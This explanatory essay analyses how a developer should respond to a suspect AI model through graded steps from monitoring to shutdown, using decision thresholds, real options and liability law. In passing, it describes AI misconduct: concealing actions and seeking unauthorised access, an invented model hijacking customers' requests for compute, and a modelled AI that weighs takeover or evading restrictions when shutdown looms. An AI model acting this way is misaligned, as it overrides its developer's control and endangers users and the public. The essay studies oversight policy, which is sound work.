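# Graded responses to a suspect AI: do they bring action forward or replace full shutdown?

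## What is a graded response to a suspect AI?

A graded response to a suspect AI is a set of restrictions ordered by severity, with full shutdown at the top. A developer may need one when the evidence against a model is troubling but inconclusive. For example, a test may have caught the model concealing what it did, or a log may show it trying to get access that nobody gave it, but the engineers cannot yet tell whether this is a real tendency or a quirk of the test. The developer also earns money from the model and uses it for some of its own research. It could leave the model alone or take every copy out of use, but most of its options lie in between.

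A model is misaligned if it pursues aims, or has habits of behaviour, that its developer did not intend. The misalignment is dangerous if it could lead to serious harm. A model is suspect if there is some evidence, but not proof, that it is dangerously misaligned.

Such a model usually runs in two places. In deployment, customers use it through the developer's own apps or through an API, which lets other companies' software send it requests. In internal use, the developer's own staff use it for tasks such as writing code, running experiments and checking other models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside the company, including in safety evaluations. In both places the model often works as an agent, taking actions over many steps (browsing, running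 programs, sending messages) instead of only answering questions.

### The steps in order

From mildest to most severe, the developer can:

1. Monitor the model more closely, recording and reviewing more of what it does without changing what it can do.
2. Limit who may use it, or how many requests it will answer.
3. Take away tools such as web access, or forbid some uses, such as running critical infrastructure.
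4. Pause its further training, or stop staff from using it in their own work.
5. Shut it down fully for a time, keeping the files so that it can return.
6. Withdraw it for good, and perhaps delete it.

A full shutdown stops every copy of the model, both at the developer and for customers, temporarily or permanently. Any lesser response is a partial step, because some use of the model continues. The residual risk is the harm we should still expect during that use.

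*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) offers an early catalogue of such measures, borrowing from how cybersecurity teams respond to incidents. It has five categories: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often anyone can call the model, restrictions on its capabilities or features, restrictions on what people may use it for, and shutdown. Each category contains several tools. To restrict capabilities, for instance, a developer might filter the model's outputs, shorten the amount of text it can take in at once, or stop it from setting itself new sub-goals. The paper treats the tools more as options to combine than as steps to take in order, so a developer could choose a mix that suits the threat, perhaps keeping a few trusted customers connected while cutting off everyone else.

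Their categories concern deployment, so shutdown in their sense includes pulling a model from the market, which could leave it in use inside the company. A model that has no customers but still writes the developer's code is only partly restricted. Some of the tools also suit misuse better than misalignment. Blocking a malicious customer removes the danger that customer poses, but if the model itself is dangerous, blocking customers only gives it fewer opportunities to do harm.

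By 2025 some developers said they had such tools ready. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that surveyed AI companies for the Winter 2025 edition of its safety index, that it could rapidly roll back a model worldwide (replace it with an earlier version) and could restrict functions such as tool use. It had rolled back GPT-4o within the past year, after an update made the model too flattering. The Chinese developer Z.ai said in the same survey that it could roll back a model globally within 12 hours and had tested this on internal deployments as well. These are the companies' own accounts, and GPT-4o was an easy case because OpenAI had already established the fault and had an earlier version to go back to. When a model is only suspect, the fault is still in doubt and the earlier version may share it.

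The idea of a sequence still appears in *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern models already in use. Its sequence for cloud platforms is to slow down access, suspend a customer, retire a model version and, in a catastrophe, terminate the platform itself.

Any such order is approximate. For a developer whose research depends on the model, pausing internal use may be more damaging than turning away half the customers. Developers also combine steps. *OpenAI Pauses Some Work on New AI Model Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (Li, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model in August 2026, out of concern about the model's hacking abilities, and added universal monitoring at the same time. If a model has no customers yet, the developer can hold back the release, as OpenAI did a month later with GPT-6.1 Astra, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing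 new model over safety concerns*.

One invented incident in *Deployment corrections* shows how the steps might follow one another. A week after the release of "Model D", a user asks it to develop a universal antiviral. The copy working on the task determines that it needs more computing power, so it breaks into other customers' requests and swaps in pieces of its own problem for other copies to solve. Between one and two in the morning, about 15 percent of answers have nothing to do with the question, and an hour later about 30 percent do not. An automatic limit then cuts off everyone except a small group of essential customers. The security team studies the odd answers these customers receive, concludes by five o'clock that there has been a hack, and orders an emergency shutdown without waking the chief executive. The team finds out only afterwards that the model itself hacked the requests.

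The partial step works well in this story because it comes quickly, keeps essential services going, and leaves some traffic running, which supplies the evidence for going further. But it also leaves a residual risk, because the hijacking continues until the shutdown. The alarm is also slow. It goes off when customers mark 3 percent of answers as unsatisfactory, but people see only about a tenth of the stray answers, so about 30 percent of answers must go wrong first, even if everyone who sees one complains.

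### Why full shutdown is expensive

Model D had been public for only a week, so switching it off causes little disruption. Companies have withdrawn real models even sooner. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, before much had come to depend on either. They worry that companies will hesitate to switch off models that many customers have built into their products.

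When a model of that sort is taken offline, the customers' applications break, and some customers move to a competitor. In certain industries, people could die because of an outage. The developer loses revenue and reputation, and it may have signed contracts that promise a minimum uptime. O'Brien and colleagues warn that such contracts could push it to bring back a dangerous model. Bengio and colleagues put the growth in revenues from leading models at over 400 percent in a year, so a developer that takes such a model offline for a week now loses, on average, more than five times as much income as it would have a year earlier.

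Anthropic's customers experienced this kind of disruption in June 2026, for reasons unrelated to misalignment. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive required the company to disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, abruptly and for every customer. Schenck (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale*, reported their return on 1 July. The models were only days old when they were disabled, and Anthropic's other models stayed available, so shutting down a long-established model with no substitute would presumably be much more disruptive.

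A developer that stops using its best model also loses ground to rivals, because its own research slows while theirs continues. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing to sell shares to the public, concludes that Anthropic will not slow down on its own, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it can get AI to improve AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has talked of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, adds that agreement may be difficult. Both companies had the general pace of development in mind, not a single suspect model, but pausing a suspect model also slows development if that model is doing the research.

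All of this assumes that the developer controls every copy of the model. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control by publishing the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that nobody can recall such a model after release. Users can also get around its built-in safeguards. Cloud companies can switch off the copies that run on their machines, as O'Brien and colleagues discuss, but copies on private computers remain beyond the developer's control. So do weights that a thief has taken or that a model has copied elsewhere by itself. The developer therefore has to take any precautions with an open-weight model before release.

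### Earlier action or a place to stop

The argument that graded responses bring action forward starts from these drawbacks. A developer whose only tool is full shutdown will do nothing until it has strong evidence. A milder step needs less evidence to justify it. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for gentle responses such as output filtering and a high one for shutdown, and they offer the milder tools partly to make it easier for developers to act as a precaution. On this view, having milder steps available lowers the action threshold, which is the probability of danger at which the developer first acts. The developer can then escalate as the evidence grows.

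Partial steps may also replace full shutdown. After taking one, decision-makers can say publicly that they have acted, and customers still have their product, so stopping there is easy to defend. Anyone inside the company who argues for shutdown then has to show that restricting the AI isn't enough, which is much harder than showing that it shouldn't be ignored. If this is right, partial steps raise the shutdown threshold, the probability of danger at which the organization chooses full shutdown. O'Brien and colleagues saw that setting this threshold too high could itself be catastrophic. They expected cost and competition to push it up, and partial steps would add to that pressure.

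Published safety policies make this somewhat plausible. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' written commitments, quotes one that mentions pausing development "when necessary" and removing a model from the market "as a last resort". The reviewers asked for more detail on what precisely would trigger either step. A trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that requires a move to a more severe step. Without one, a developer can keep choosing milder steps and putting off the last resort. This gap in a written policy does not show that any developer has stopped at too mild a step.

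Both effects could occur in the same company with the same model. Partial steps might bring action forward while the evidence is weak and the company would otherwise do nothing, then replace a full shutdown once the evidence is strong. Whether partial steps are worthwhile overall depends on how often each effect occurs and how much harm follows when it does.

Substitution means taking a partial step when the organization would otherwise have chosen full shutdown. It is sometimes the right choice. Stalling is the mistaken kind of substitution, in which the organization stays at a partial step even though the evidence warrants full shutdown.

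Sometimes a developer is right to stop short of a full shutdown. If taking away a model's web access removes nearly all of the danger and leaves most of the value, a full shutdown would lose that value for very little added safety. A developer that chooses the restriction in that case does so because it is better than the options it had before, not out of timidity.

Another possibility is that the organization bears only part of the harm. The developer loses revenue from a shutdown, but if a misaligned model causes a disaster, much of the damage may fall on people who are neither customers nor shareholders. A calculation that is sound for the company is then wrong for everyone else. Anthropic, for example, warns in its share prospectus that government actions could cost it revenue, disrupt its business and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions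 could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the long filing contains little about the risks to the rest of the world. Because a prospectus exists to warn investors, this is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a suspect model, but it does illustrate how a company that has to count its own losses can leave out harm to others.

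Or people may be drawn to the middle option because it is in the middle. A manager who can only keep the AI running or shut it down might shut it down. If the same manager, with the same evidence, could also restrict the AI, restriction may look like the sensible compromise whatever its merits. This bias doesn't require a selfish motive, so an independent safety board could be as prone to it as a chief executive.

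All of these look the same from outside, where people see only a restricted model and an announcement that the investigation continues, but the remedies differ. Making developers pay for harm to outsiders would correct a calculation that gives that harm too little weight, but would do little to change a committee's preference for compromise. A rule that forces the committee to escalate would counter that preference, but would do damage in cases where the partial step was right.

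## How does a cheaper step change the evidence needed to act?

A short calculation can distinguish between two of these explanations: that restriction really is the better choice for the developer, and that the developer ignores other people's losses. The calculation assumes that the developer decides only once, based on the evidence it has that day.

Suppose an AI is dangerous with probability p, and that a dangerous AI does harm H if nobody restricts it. Full shutdown costs S, whether or not the AI was dangerous, and removes all of the harm. A partial step costs R, which is less than S, but removes only a fraction r of the harm. With everything in the same units, the expected costs are:

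- doing nothing: pH
- partial step: R + (1 − r)pH
- full shutdown: S

The term (1 − r)pH is the residual risk. An organization that wants to keep losses down picks the option with the lowest total expected loss.

### When shutdown is the only tool

Without the partial step, the organization should shut the AI down once pH is greater than S, so the shutdown threshold for p is S/H. If the loss from a shutdown (S) is 100 and the harm (H) would be 1,000, the threshold is 10%. These numbers, like all the AI figures in the worked example that follows, illustrate how thresholds move and are not estimates for any real AI.

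The same ratio applies whenever people must decide whether to protect themselves against something that may not happen. Roulston and Smith call it the cost-loss ratio in *The boy who cried wolf*, a paper about when to issue warnings.

In a medical example, Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013), in *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, calculated when a nurse in rural Burkina Faso should treat a feverish patient for malaria. They estimated that untreated malaria kills an extra 3.7% of the children under five who have it, but only 0.14% of older patients, and assumed that the treatment kills one patient in 10,000. Counting only deaths, the nurse should treat a small child if the chance of malaria is above 0.3%, and an older patient if it is above 7.1%. The drug is equally risky for both, but the disease is far more dangerous to the child, so weaker evidence is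 enough to treat the child. Similarly, if the AI could do ten times as much harm, the shutdown threshold would fall from 10% to 1%.

### Adding the partial step

The partial step is better than doing nothing when the expected harm it removes, rpH, is greater than the loss it causes, R, so the threshold for acting is p = R/(rH). Shutdown is better than the partial step when the remaining expected harm, (1 − r)pH, is greater than the extra loss from full shutdown, S − R, so the shutdown threshold is now p = (S − R)/((1 − r)H).

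Say the partial step costs 10 and removes 60% of the harm. The organization should then restrict the AI from 10/600, or 1.7%, and shut it down from 90/400, or 22.5%. Before, it did nothing until 10% and then shut down. Here are the expected costs at four levels of evidence:

| Probability of danger | Do nothing | Partial step | Full shutdown | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 14 | 100 | Do nothing |
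| 5% | 50 | 30 | 100 | Partial step |
| 15% | 150 | 70 | 100 | Partial step |
| 30% | 300 | 130 | 100 | Full shutdown |

A partial step that leads the organization to act at a lower probability always leads it to shut down at a higher one too. At probability S/H, doing nothing and shutting down both cost S, while the partial step costs R + (1 − r)S, which is less than S only if R < rS. If that condition holds, the partial step is the cheapest option at S/H and for some distance on either side, so it replaces doing nothing just below S/H and shutdown just above it. Otherwise, the partial step is not strictly the cheapest option at any probability. The conditions for the two shifts, that R/(rH) is below S/H and that (S − R)/((1 − r)H) is above S/H, both simplify to R < rS. In the example rS is 60, so the step is worth having as long as it costs less than 60.

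Any partial step worth having raises the threshold for full shutdown. It lets an organization act on weaker evidence, but it also means that at some levels of evidence where the organization would previously have shut the AI down, it now takes only the partial step.

Doctors have used a pair of thresholds like this for decades. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) considers a doctor who can withhold treatment, treat at once, or run a test and base the decision on the result. The doctor should do nothing below a "testing" threshold, treat without a test above a "test-treatment" threshold, and test only in between. The test corresponds to the partial step. It has a cost or risk, and because it misses some ill patients, testing first prevents only part of the harm that treating everyone would prevent. But a test also produces information, a benefit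 that the calculation for AI does not count for the partial step.

The gap between the thresholds can be very wide. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews such calculations for tuberculosis, including for an unstable outpatient with HIV who may have the disease in the lungs. Clinicians' choices in hypothetical cases implied that, with no test available, they would treat this patient once the probability of TB reached 29.1%. When a rapid genetic test is available, testing is worthwhile from 0.92%, and treating without a test is worthwhile only from 77%.

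The range between the two thresholds, where testing is worthwhile, can also be narrow. For patients aged five and over in the dry season, Bisoffi and colleagues found that a malaria test split the 7.1% threshold into 1.8% and 89.9% when they counted only deaths. When they added the price of the drug and the test, the single threshold was 52.5%, and the test split it into 50.6% and 54.7%. The test cost €0.71 and would have stopped being worth using at €0.75. Bisoffi and colleagues call this limit the maximal test cost, and it serves the same purpose as rS. In the rainy season the limit was only €0.64, so on cost grounds the nurse should never have tested patients in this age group.

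A developer usually has more than one partial step to choose from, which widens the middle range further. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* makes a similar point about medical tests. The standard calculation treats a test's accuracy as fixed, but many tests give a reading on a scale, and the best cut-off depends on how likely the disease was beforehand. Ignoring that choice of cut-off leads to too little testing. Now suppose the AI developer adds a harsher restriction that costs 40 and removes 90% of the harm. It should use the mild step from a probability of 1.7%, the harsh one from 10%, and full shutdown only from 60%. A developer with a strong step just below shutdown might therefore be right to shut down an AI only rarely.

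### Rational substitution and stalling

At 15%, an organization without the partial step would shut the AI down, at a cost of 100. With the partial step, it restricts the AI instead, at an expected cost of 70. This substitution is right because it lowers the expected cost. An outsider therefore can't show that the organization is stalling just by pointing out that it would once have shut the AI down on this evidence and now doesn't. They would need to show that the risk remaining under the restriction is greater than the extra cost of a shutdown, which requires some idea of how well the restriction works.

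The developer also needs to know how much of the harm the step removes, and its estimate could easily be wrong. For example, it can count the web requests it blocks, but not the routes around the block that it never thought of. Suppose it believes the step removes 60% of the harm when the true figure is 20%. Shutdown is then the right choice once the probability reaches 90/800, or 11.25%, but the developer waits until 22.5%. Between those two figures it is stalling, even though it is honest and its arithmetic is correct.

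The same error makes the developer restrict the AI between 1.7% and 5%, when it should have left it alone. This adds at most 7 to the expected loss. Just below 22.5%, the error adds up to 90, because restricting the AI has an expected loss of 190, compared with 100 for a shutdown. A rough estimate of r is therefore enough when the developer first restricts an AI, but it needs a much better one when it uses the restriction as a reason not to shut down.

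Shutdown may also come late for reasons unrelated to partial steps. The calculated threshold for treating tuberculosis is around a 2% to 3% chance that the patient has it, yet most physicians say they would not treat a patient whose chance is below 20% to 50%. de Rooij and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that clinicians seem to count a death from unnecessary treatment as worse than a death from withholding treatment. In a Rwandan survey they review, allowing for cost and regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, still far below the 52.5% the health workers gave by intuition. If executives feel the same way about an unnecessary shutdown, they will shut down late even when they have no milder option.

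### When the developer bears only part of the harm

The analysis so far assumes that the organization counts all harm, whoever suffers it. A company that cares only about its own losses would ignore any harm beyond what it could pay before going bankrupt. Shavell (1986) argues in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one. An electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because it can lose only what it owns.

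In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) applies this to AI, arguing that no AI company could pay for a disaster on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, or the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. The victims would bear the rest. Insurance adds little, since Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) puts OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks at no more than about $300 million, and even that figure is disputed. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which is campaigning for stricter liability, adds that developers use contracts with other businesses to shift responsibility onto smaller firms. But a company's leaders may care about strangers, or expect to suffer in the disaster themselves, so they may take into account more of the harm than the company would pay for.

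Suppose the developer counts a fifth of the harm, or 200 out of 1,000. If shutdown is its only tool, it shuts the AI down once the probability that the AI is dangerous reaches 100/200, or 50%. With the partial step available, it restricts the AI at 10/120, or 8.3%, and never shuts it down. Even if it is certain that the AI is dangerous, its total loss is 10 + 80 = 90 under restriction and 100 under shutdown. Society's total loss under restriction in that case is 410.

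Similarly, in the malaria study, the standard drug is not worth giving to patients aged five and over at the lowest value the researchers put on preventing a death, €525, even when the nurse is certain that they have malaria. The drug costs about €2 and prevents an expected loss of about €0.74. An option may never be worth choosing, however strong the evidence, if the person choosing puts a low enough value on preventing the harm.

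This developer's partial step makes society better off when the probability of danger is between 8.3% and 50%, because the developer would otherwise have done nothing. At 30%, it reduces society's expected loss from 300 to 130. Above 50%, the step makes society worse off, because the developer would otherwise have shut the AI down. At 80%, it raises the expected loss from 100 to 330.

Whether the partial step is good overall depends on how strong the evidence usually is. At any p, society gains 600p − 10 in the lower range and loses 400p − 90 in the upper range. Roulston and Smith simplify their problem by assuming that every probability from 0 to 1 is equally common. If the same is true of alarms about AI, the expected gain per alarm from the lower range is 69 and the expected loss from the upper range is 105, so society would be better off without the partial step.

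But most alarms about AI are probably not strong, because tests often misfire and logs are hard to interpret. If nine alarms in ten fall below 50%, and the probabilities are spread evenly on each side of that line, the gain is 124 and the loss is 21. The gain and loss are equal when about 60% of alarms fall below 50%.

The result also depends on how much of the harm the developer counts. If it counts a share s, each threshold is simply divided by s. The table gives the results for four kinds of developer, again with every probability equally common:

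| Share of harm counted | Shuts down from, without partial step | Restricts from | Shuts down from, with partial step | Society's gain | Society's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 1.7% | 22.5% | 5 | 0 |
| Half | 20% | 3.3% | 45% | 10 | 10 |
| One fifth | 50% | 8.3% | Never | 69 | 105 |
| One twentieth | Never | 33.3% | Never | 260 | 0 |

A developer that counts all of the harm and judges the partial step correctly cannot do worse by having it as an extra option. The step also does no damage with the most careless developer, which would never have shut the AI down anyway. The danger is with developers in between. In this example, any developer that counts between 10% and 22.5% of the harm would eventually shut the AI down without the partial step, but never does so with it.

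### Bankruptcy and the law

Counting a fixed share of the harm is not quite the same as having a limit on what one can lose. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish the two in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*. A company pays a share of the harm on average if, for example, only one victim in five manages to bring it to court, while bankruptcy limits the total it can lose. They find that the two lead to the same precautions only if the precautions make an accident less likely rather than less severe, and don't use up money that would otherwise go to the victims.

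If the developer can lose at most 200, its choice depends on what the partial step does. If a restriction makes the disaster 60% less likely, the thresholds are the same as for the developer that counts a fifth of the harm. But a restriction that cuts the disaster's size from 1,000 to 400 without making it less likely is worth nothing to the developer, which goes bankrupt either way. The developer will never use that restriction, and will do nothing until the probability reaches 50% and then shut down. Limits on the number of users or requests might well have this problem, since they could shrink a disaster without making it much less likely.

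Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, makes the same point with larger numbers. A developer worth less than a trillion dollars can choose between an AI release with a 1% risk of causing a trillion dollars of damage and a more profitable one with a 1% risk of causing five trillion. Under strict liability, the developer must pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was, so it has no reason to choose the safer release. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it was careless, so it has a reason to take more care because a jury might then let it off.

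Another of Ramakrishnan's examples comes close to a graded response. A developer with assets of $5 billion faces a 2% risk of causing $200 billion of harm. It can spend $10 million to cut the risk to 1%, $50 million to cut it to 0.5%, or $200 million to cut it to 0.1%. Under strict liability, the expected cost to the company is $100 million if it does nothing and $60 million, $75 million and $205 million for the three levels of precaution, so it will choose the cheapest precaution. The most expensive precaution is by far the best for society, with a total expected cost of $400 million, compared with about $2 billion for the cheapest.

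Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability partly for this reason, and Shavell also found that negligence does more to encourage care among companies that could not pay for the harm they might cause. I doubt this carries over to shutdown. A negligence rule rewards a careful company by excusing it from paying for accidents that happen anyway, but after a full shutdown there are no accidents to excuse. In the worked example, shutdown costs the developer 100 under either rule. But if the court accepts restricting the AI as reasonable care, the cost of that partial step falls from 10 + 80p to 10. Negligence would then encourage developers to restrict the AI and give them even less reason to shut it down. If the court did not accept the partial step as reasonable care, the developer would face the same costs as under strict liability.

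Friedman would instead make the other leading AI companies pay whatever the responsible company can't, in proportion to how risky each of them is. The company that caused the disaster would still lose no more than it has, but its rivals would have a reason to watch it and press it to be careful. To get this developer to shut down at 50%, their pressure would have to make it act as though it bore 45% of the harm instead of 20%.

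### What the calculation leaves out

The probability p depends partly on how hard the developer investigates, and Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of lawsuits discourages companies from investigating. A record of thorough testing may help a company show that it was careful, but it also gives the victims' lawyers evidence that the company knew about the danger. A developer that avoids investigating may never estimate p above 8.3%, in which case it won't take even the partial step.

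The calculation also allows only one decision, so it leaves out the value of waiting for more evidence. A developer may restrict an AI today partly to learn more before deciding whether to shut it down. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that an economy should adopt a new technology gradually when it can learn about the risks over time.

Finally, treating the fraction r as fixed assumes that the AI behaves the same after the restriction as before it. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) considers an AI agent that earns a reward in each period until humans shut it down, and that can instead try to take control, at some loss to itself. A higher chance of shutdown in each period lowers the reward the agent can expect from cooperating, which makes a takeover more attractive. If a misaligned AI could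 infer from a restriction that shutdown was close, it might try to get around the restriction or act sooner. If the developer measured r at 0.6 before imposing the restriction, and the AI's reaction then lowered r to 0.2, the developer might keep waiting for 22.5% when the right threshold had fallen to 11.25%.

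## When is it worth restricting a model while investigating?

A developer that restricts a suspect model can usually study it for a few weeks and then choose again, which the one-shot calculation did not allow. Economists call the freedom to choose when to act, such as when to open a mine or build a dam, a real option. The name comes from finance, where an option is a contract that lets its owner buy or sell something later at an agreed price, without having to. Anyone who acts today gives up the chance to see how things turn out first.

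### Why waiting can be worth paying for

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, applied this reasoning to the natural environment, and the economist Claude Henry reached much the same result separately that year. Suppose a dam would be worth 100 but would flood a valley. A survey next year will show whether the valley is worth 180 or nothing, with equal probability. The valley is worth 90 on average, so a planner who has to decide today builds the dam. If the planner can wait for the survey, they build only if the valley turns out to be worthless, and so get 100 half the time and 180 the other half, or 140 on average. Being able to wait is therefore worth 40, and the planner should accept a year's delay if it costs less than that.

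The example works because only one of the two choices is permanent. A planner who leaves the valley alone can still build next year, but flooding it can't be undone. Arrow and Fisher concluded that people who expect to learn more should be more reluctant to make the permanent choice than a comparison of averages suggests.

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the same rule for companies: a company should invest only when delay costs more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting. The rule matters when a company can't get its money back and is able to delay, and according to *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990), most business investments meet both conditions. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis adds that waiting must also offer a chance to learn something. For a suspect AI, that chance to learn is the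 most doubtful of the three conditions.

The result also doesn't always hold when the choice isn't all-or-nothing. If the planner could flood part of the valley, the prospect of a survey would not always favour flooding less of it today. A graded response consists of partial choices like this, so a developer can't assume that the prospect of better evidence favours a milder step or a harsher one, and has to work out the losses from each.

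### Both mistakes may be permanent

A developer that suspects its model could make a permanent mistake by shutting it down or by leaving it running. A disaster that kills people can't be undone, which is a reason to stop the model now and keep the option of bringing it back. But a shutdown may not be fully reversible either, because lost customers may never return and a rival that has pulled ahead in research may stay ahead. The OECD makes the general point that the costs of a policy can be as irreversible as the damage it prevents, and gives the example of spending on equipment with only one use, such as fishing fleets. The rule "don't do anything irreversible" therefore doesn't help the developer decide, since it can be used to argue for either choice.

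A shutdown does little permanent damage in its first days and more as customers give up waiting, so a short one is much easier to undo than a long one. Anthropic was able to bring back Fable 5 within weeks of the government order that took it offline. But a dangerous model left in use can cause a disaster on the first day, so even a short delay in stopping it could be fatal.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) separates reversible from irreversible threats arising from the company's own use of its models, and argues in both cases that the company's precautions would probably prevent a catastrophe. The separation is sensible, because a precaution that catches a problem a week late may be good enough for a reversible threat but useless against an irreversible one.

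### How long a business should wait before closing

The theory of real options also covers the decision to close something that is already running. Avinash Dixit's 1989 paper *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* considers a business whose income moves up and down at random. In a simplified version, where income has no overall trend and the business can never reopen, the owner should close it once yearly income falls to

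X* = b/(1 + b) × (C − iE)

where:

- X* is the exit trigger, the yearly income at which closing becomes the best choice
- C is the yearly cost of running the business
- E is the one-off cost of closing it, such as severance pay and cleaning up the site
- i is the yearly interest rate
- b is ½(√(1 + 8i/v²) − 1), where v is the volatility of income, roughly the size of a typical percentage change over a year.

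If the owner knew that income would stay the same, the trigger would be C − iE, the running cost minus the interest saved by putting off the cost of closing. Uncertainty multiplies this by b/(1 + b), which is always less than 1. Take a business that costs 100 a year to run and 200 to close, with interest at 5%. With no uncertainty, it should close when income falls below 90. With a volatility of 10%, it should stay open until income falls to 66, and with a volatility of 20%, until 48. At an income of 48 it's losing more than half of what it spends, but until then the chance of a recovery is worth more than the losses.

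If the owner can pay to reopen a closed business, they wait until income is well above the running cost. While income is between the levels that trigger closing and reopening, an open business stays open and a closed one stays closed. Dixit calls this hysteresis, the persistence of an effect after its cause has gone, and finds that it is significant even when opening and closing cost little. A developer could likewise, without being inconsistent, keep an established model in use but refuse to release a new one on identical evidence.

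Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* adds the option of temporary suspension. The owner of an oil tanker can lay the ship up when freight rates are low, pay for its upkeep, and later either send it back to sea or scrap it. With this option, the owner stops sailing the ship at freight rates that would not yet justify scrapping it, and rates must fall further before scrapping is worthwhile. A partial step had the same two effects in the one-shot calculation.

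Managers of real mines seem to behave roughly like this. Alberto Moel and Peter Tufano's 2002 study of 285 North American gold mines between 1988 and 1997 found that closures depended on the price and volatility of gold and the costs of running and closing the mine, much as the theory predicts. The mines also showed hysteresis. But whether a company closed one mine depended partly on how its other mines were doing, which the standard theory does not include. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* finds that decisions to add capacity at Canadian copper mines also fit the trigger prices the theory implies, although expanding a mine is a different decision from closing one.

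These studies suggest that a late closure isn't always a sign of weakness, because keeping a mine open through a bad period can be good management. But they are a poor guide to AI in two respects. A mine owner can check the price of gold every day, but nobody publishes a daily measure of how dangerous a suspect model is. And a mine that stays open too long mainly loses its owner's money, a little each month, whereas the harm from keeping a dangerous model in use could come all at once and fall on other people.

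### An inquiry that takes a month

Suppose a developer can find out for certain within a month whether a suspect model is dangerous. If it is dangerous and stays in full use for that month, there is a 20% chance of a disaster that costs 1,000. Restricting the model lowers the chance to 8% and costs 5. A temporary stop removes the risk and costs 30. Withdrawing the model for good costs 100, now or later. After the inquiry, the developer withdraws the model if it is dangerous and restores it to full use otherwise. These numbers are again invented for illustration.

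As before, p is the probability that the model is dangerous. Full use has an expected cost of 200p from the disaster. It also costs another 80p, because in the 80% of cases where a dangerous model hasn't caused a disaster by the end of the month, the developer pays 100 to withdraw it. (If there has been a disaster, the 1,000 already includes the loss of the model.) The four expected costs are:

- full use: 280p
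- restriction: 5 + 172p
- temporary stop: 30 + 100p
- permanent withdrawal: 100

| Probability of danger | Full use | Restriction | Temporary stop | Withdrawal | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8 | 10 | 33 | 100 | Full use |
| 10% | 28 | 22 | 40 | 100 | Restriction |
| 25% | 70 | 48 | 55 | 100 | Restriction |
| 50% | 140 | 91 | 80 | 100 | Temporary stop |
| 80% | 224 | 143 | 110 | 100 | Withdrawal |

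Restriction is best from 4.6% to 34.7%, a temporary stop from 34.7% to 70%, and withdrawal above that. If the developer couldn't restrict the model, a temporary stop would be best starting at 16.7%. Restriction therefore replaces full use between 4.6% and 16.7%, and replaces a temporary full shutdown between 16.7% and 34.7%. The second range is wider in this example, and restricting the model instead of shutting it down is right throughout that range, provided the inquiry settles the question in a month.

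Most of the reduction in expected loss comes from the inquiry, not the restriction. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous. If it had to make a permanent decision today, its expected loss would be 100 whether it withdrew the model or kept it in full use, assuming that a dangerous model left in use eventually causes the disaster. If it investigated for a month with the model in full use, its expected loss would be 28. Restricting the model during that month would lower the figure to 22. The inquiry therefore reduces the expected loss by 72, and the restriction reduces it by about 6 more. A company that defends a restriction by citing the value of waiting for evidence is relying mostly on the value of an inquiry, so it needs to be conducting one.

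This value is easy to overstate, partly because economists have measured option value in two ways. Arrow, Fisher and Henry's measure is the value of learning to someone who will wait in any case. Dixit and Pindyck's is the net value of waiting, after subtracting what is lost by waiting. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examined how the two are related, and Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, worked out the exact relation. At 10%, a developer that restricted the model for a month and learned nothing would expect to lose 105, compared with 22 if it held the inquiry, so learning is worth about 83. Compared with deciding today, though, the restriction and inquiry together save only about 78. The difference of 5 is the loss from the restriction itself, which is small here but grows with every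 month the restriction lasts.

In the example, the best choice also depends heavily on whether the developer can reverse a shutdown with little loss. Suppose it has kept an older model ready to take over, so that the loss from a month's stop is 15 instead of 30. The temporary stop then becomes the best choice once the probability reaches 13.9%, rather than 34.7%. But if the loss from a month's stop is more than about 45, a temporary stop is never the best choice, and the developer should keep restricting the model until the probability reaches 55% and then withdraw it permanently.

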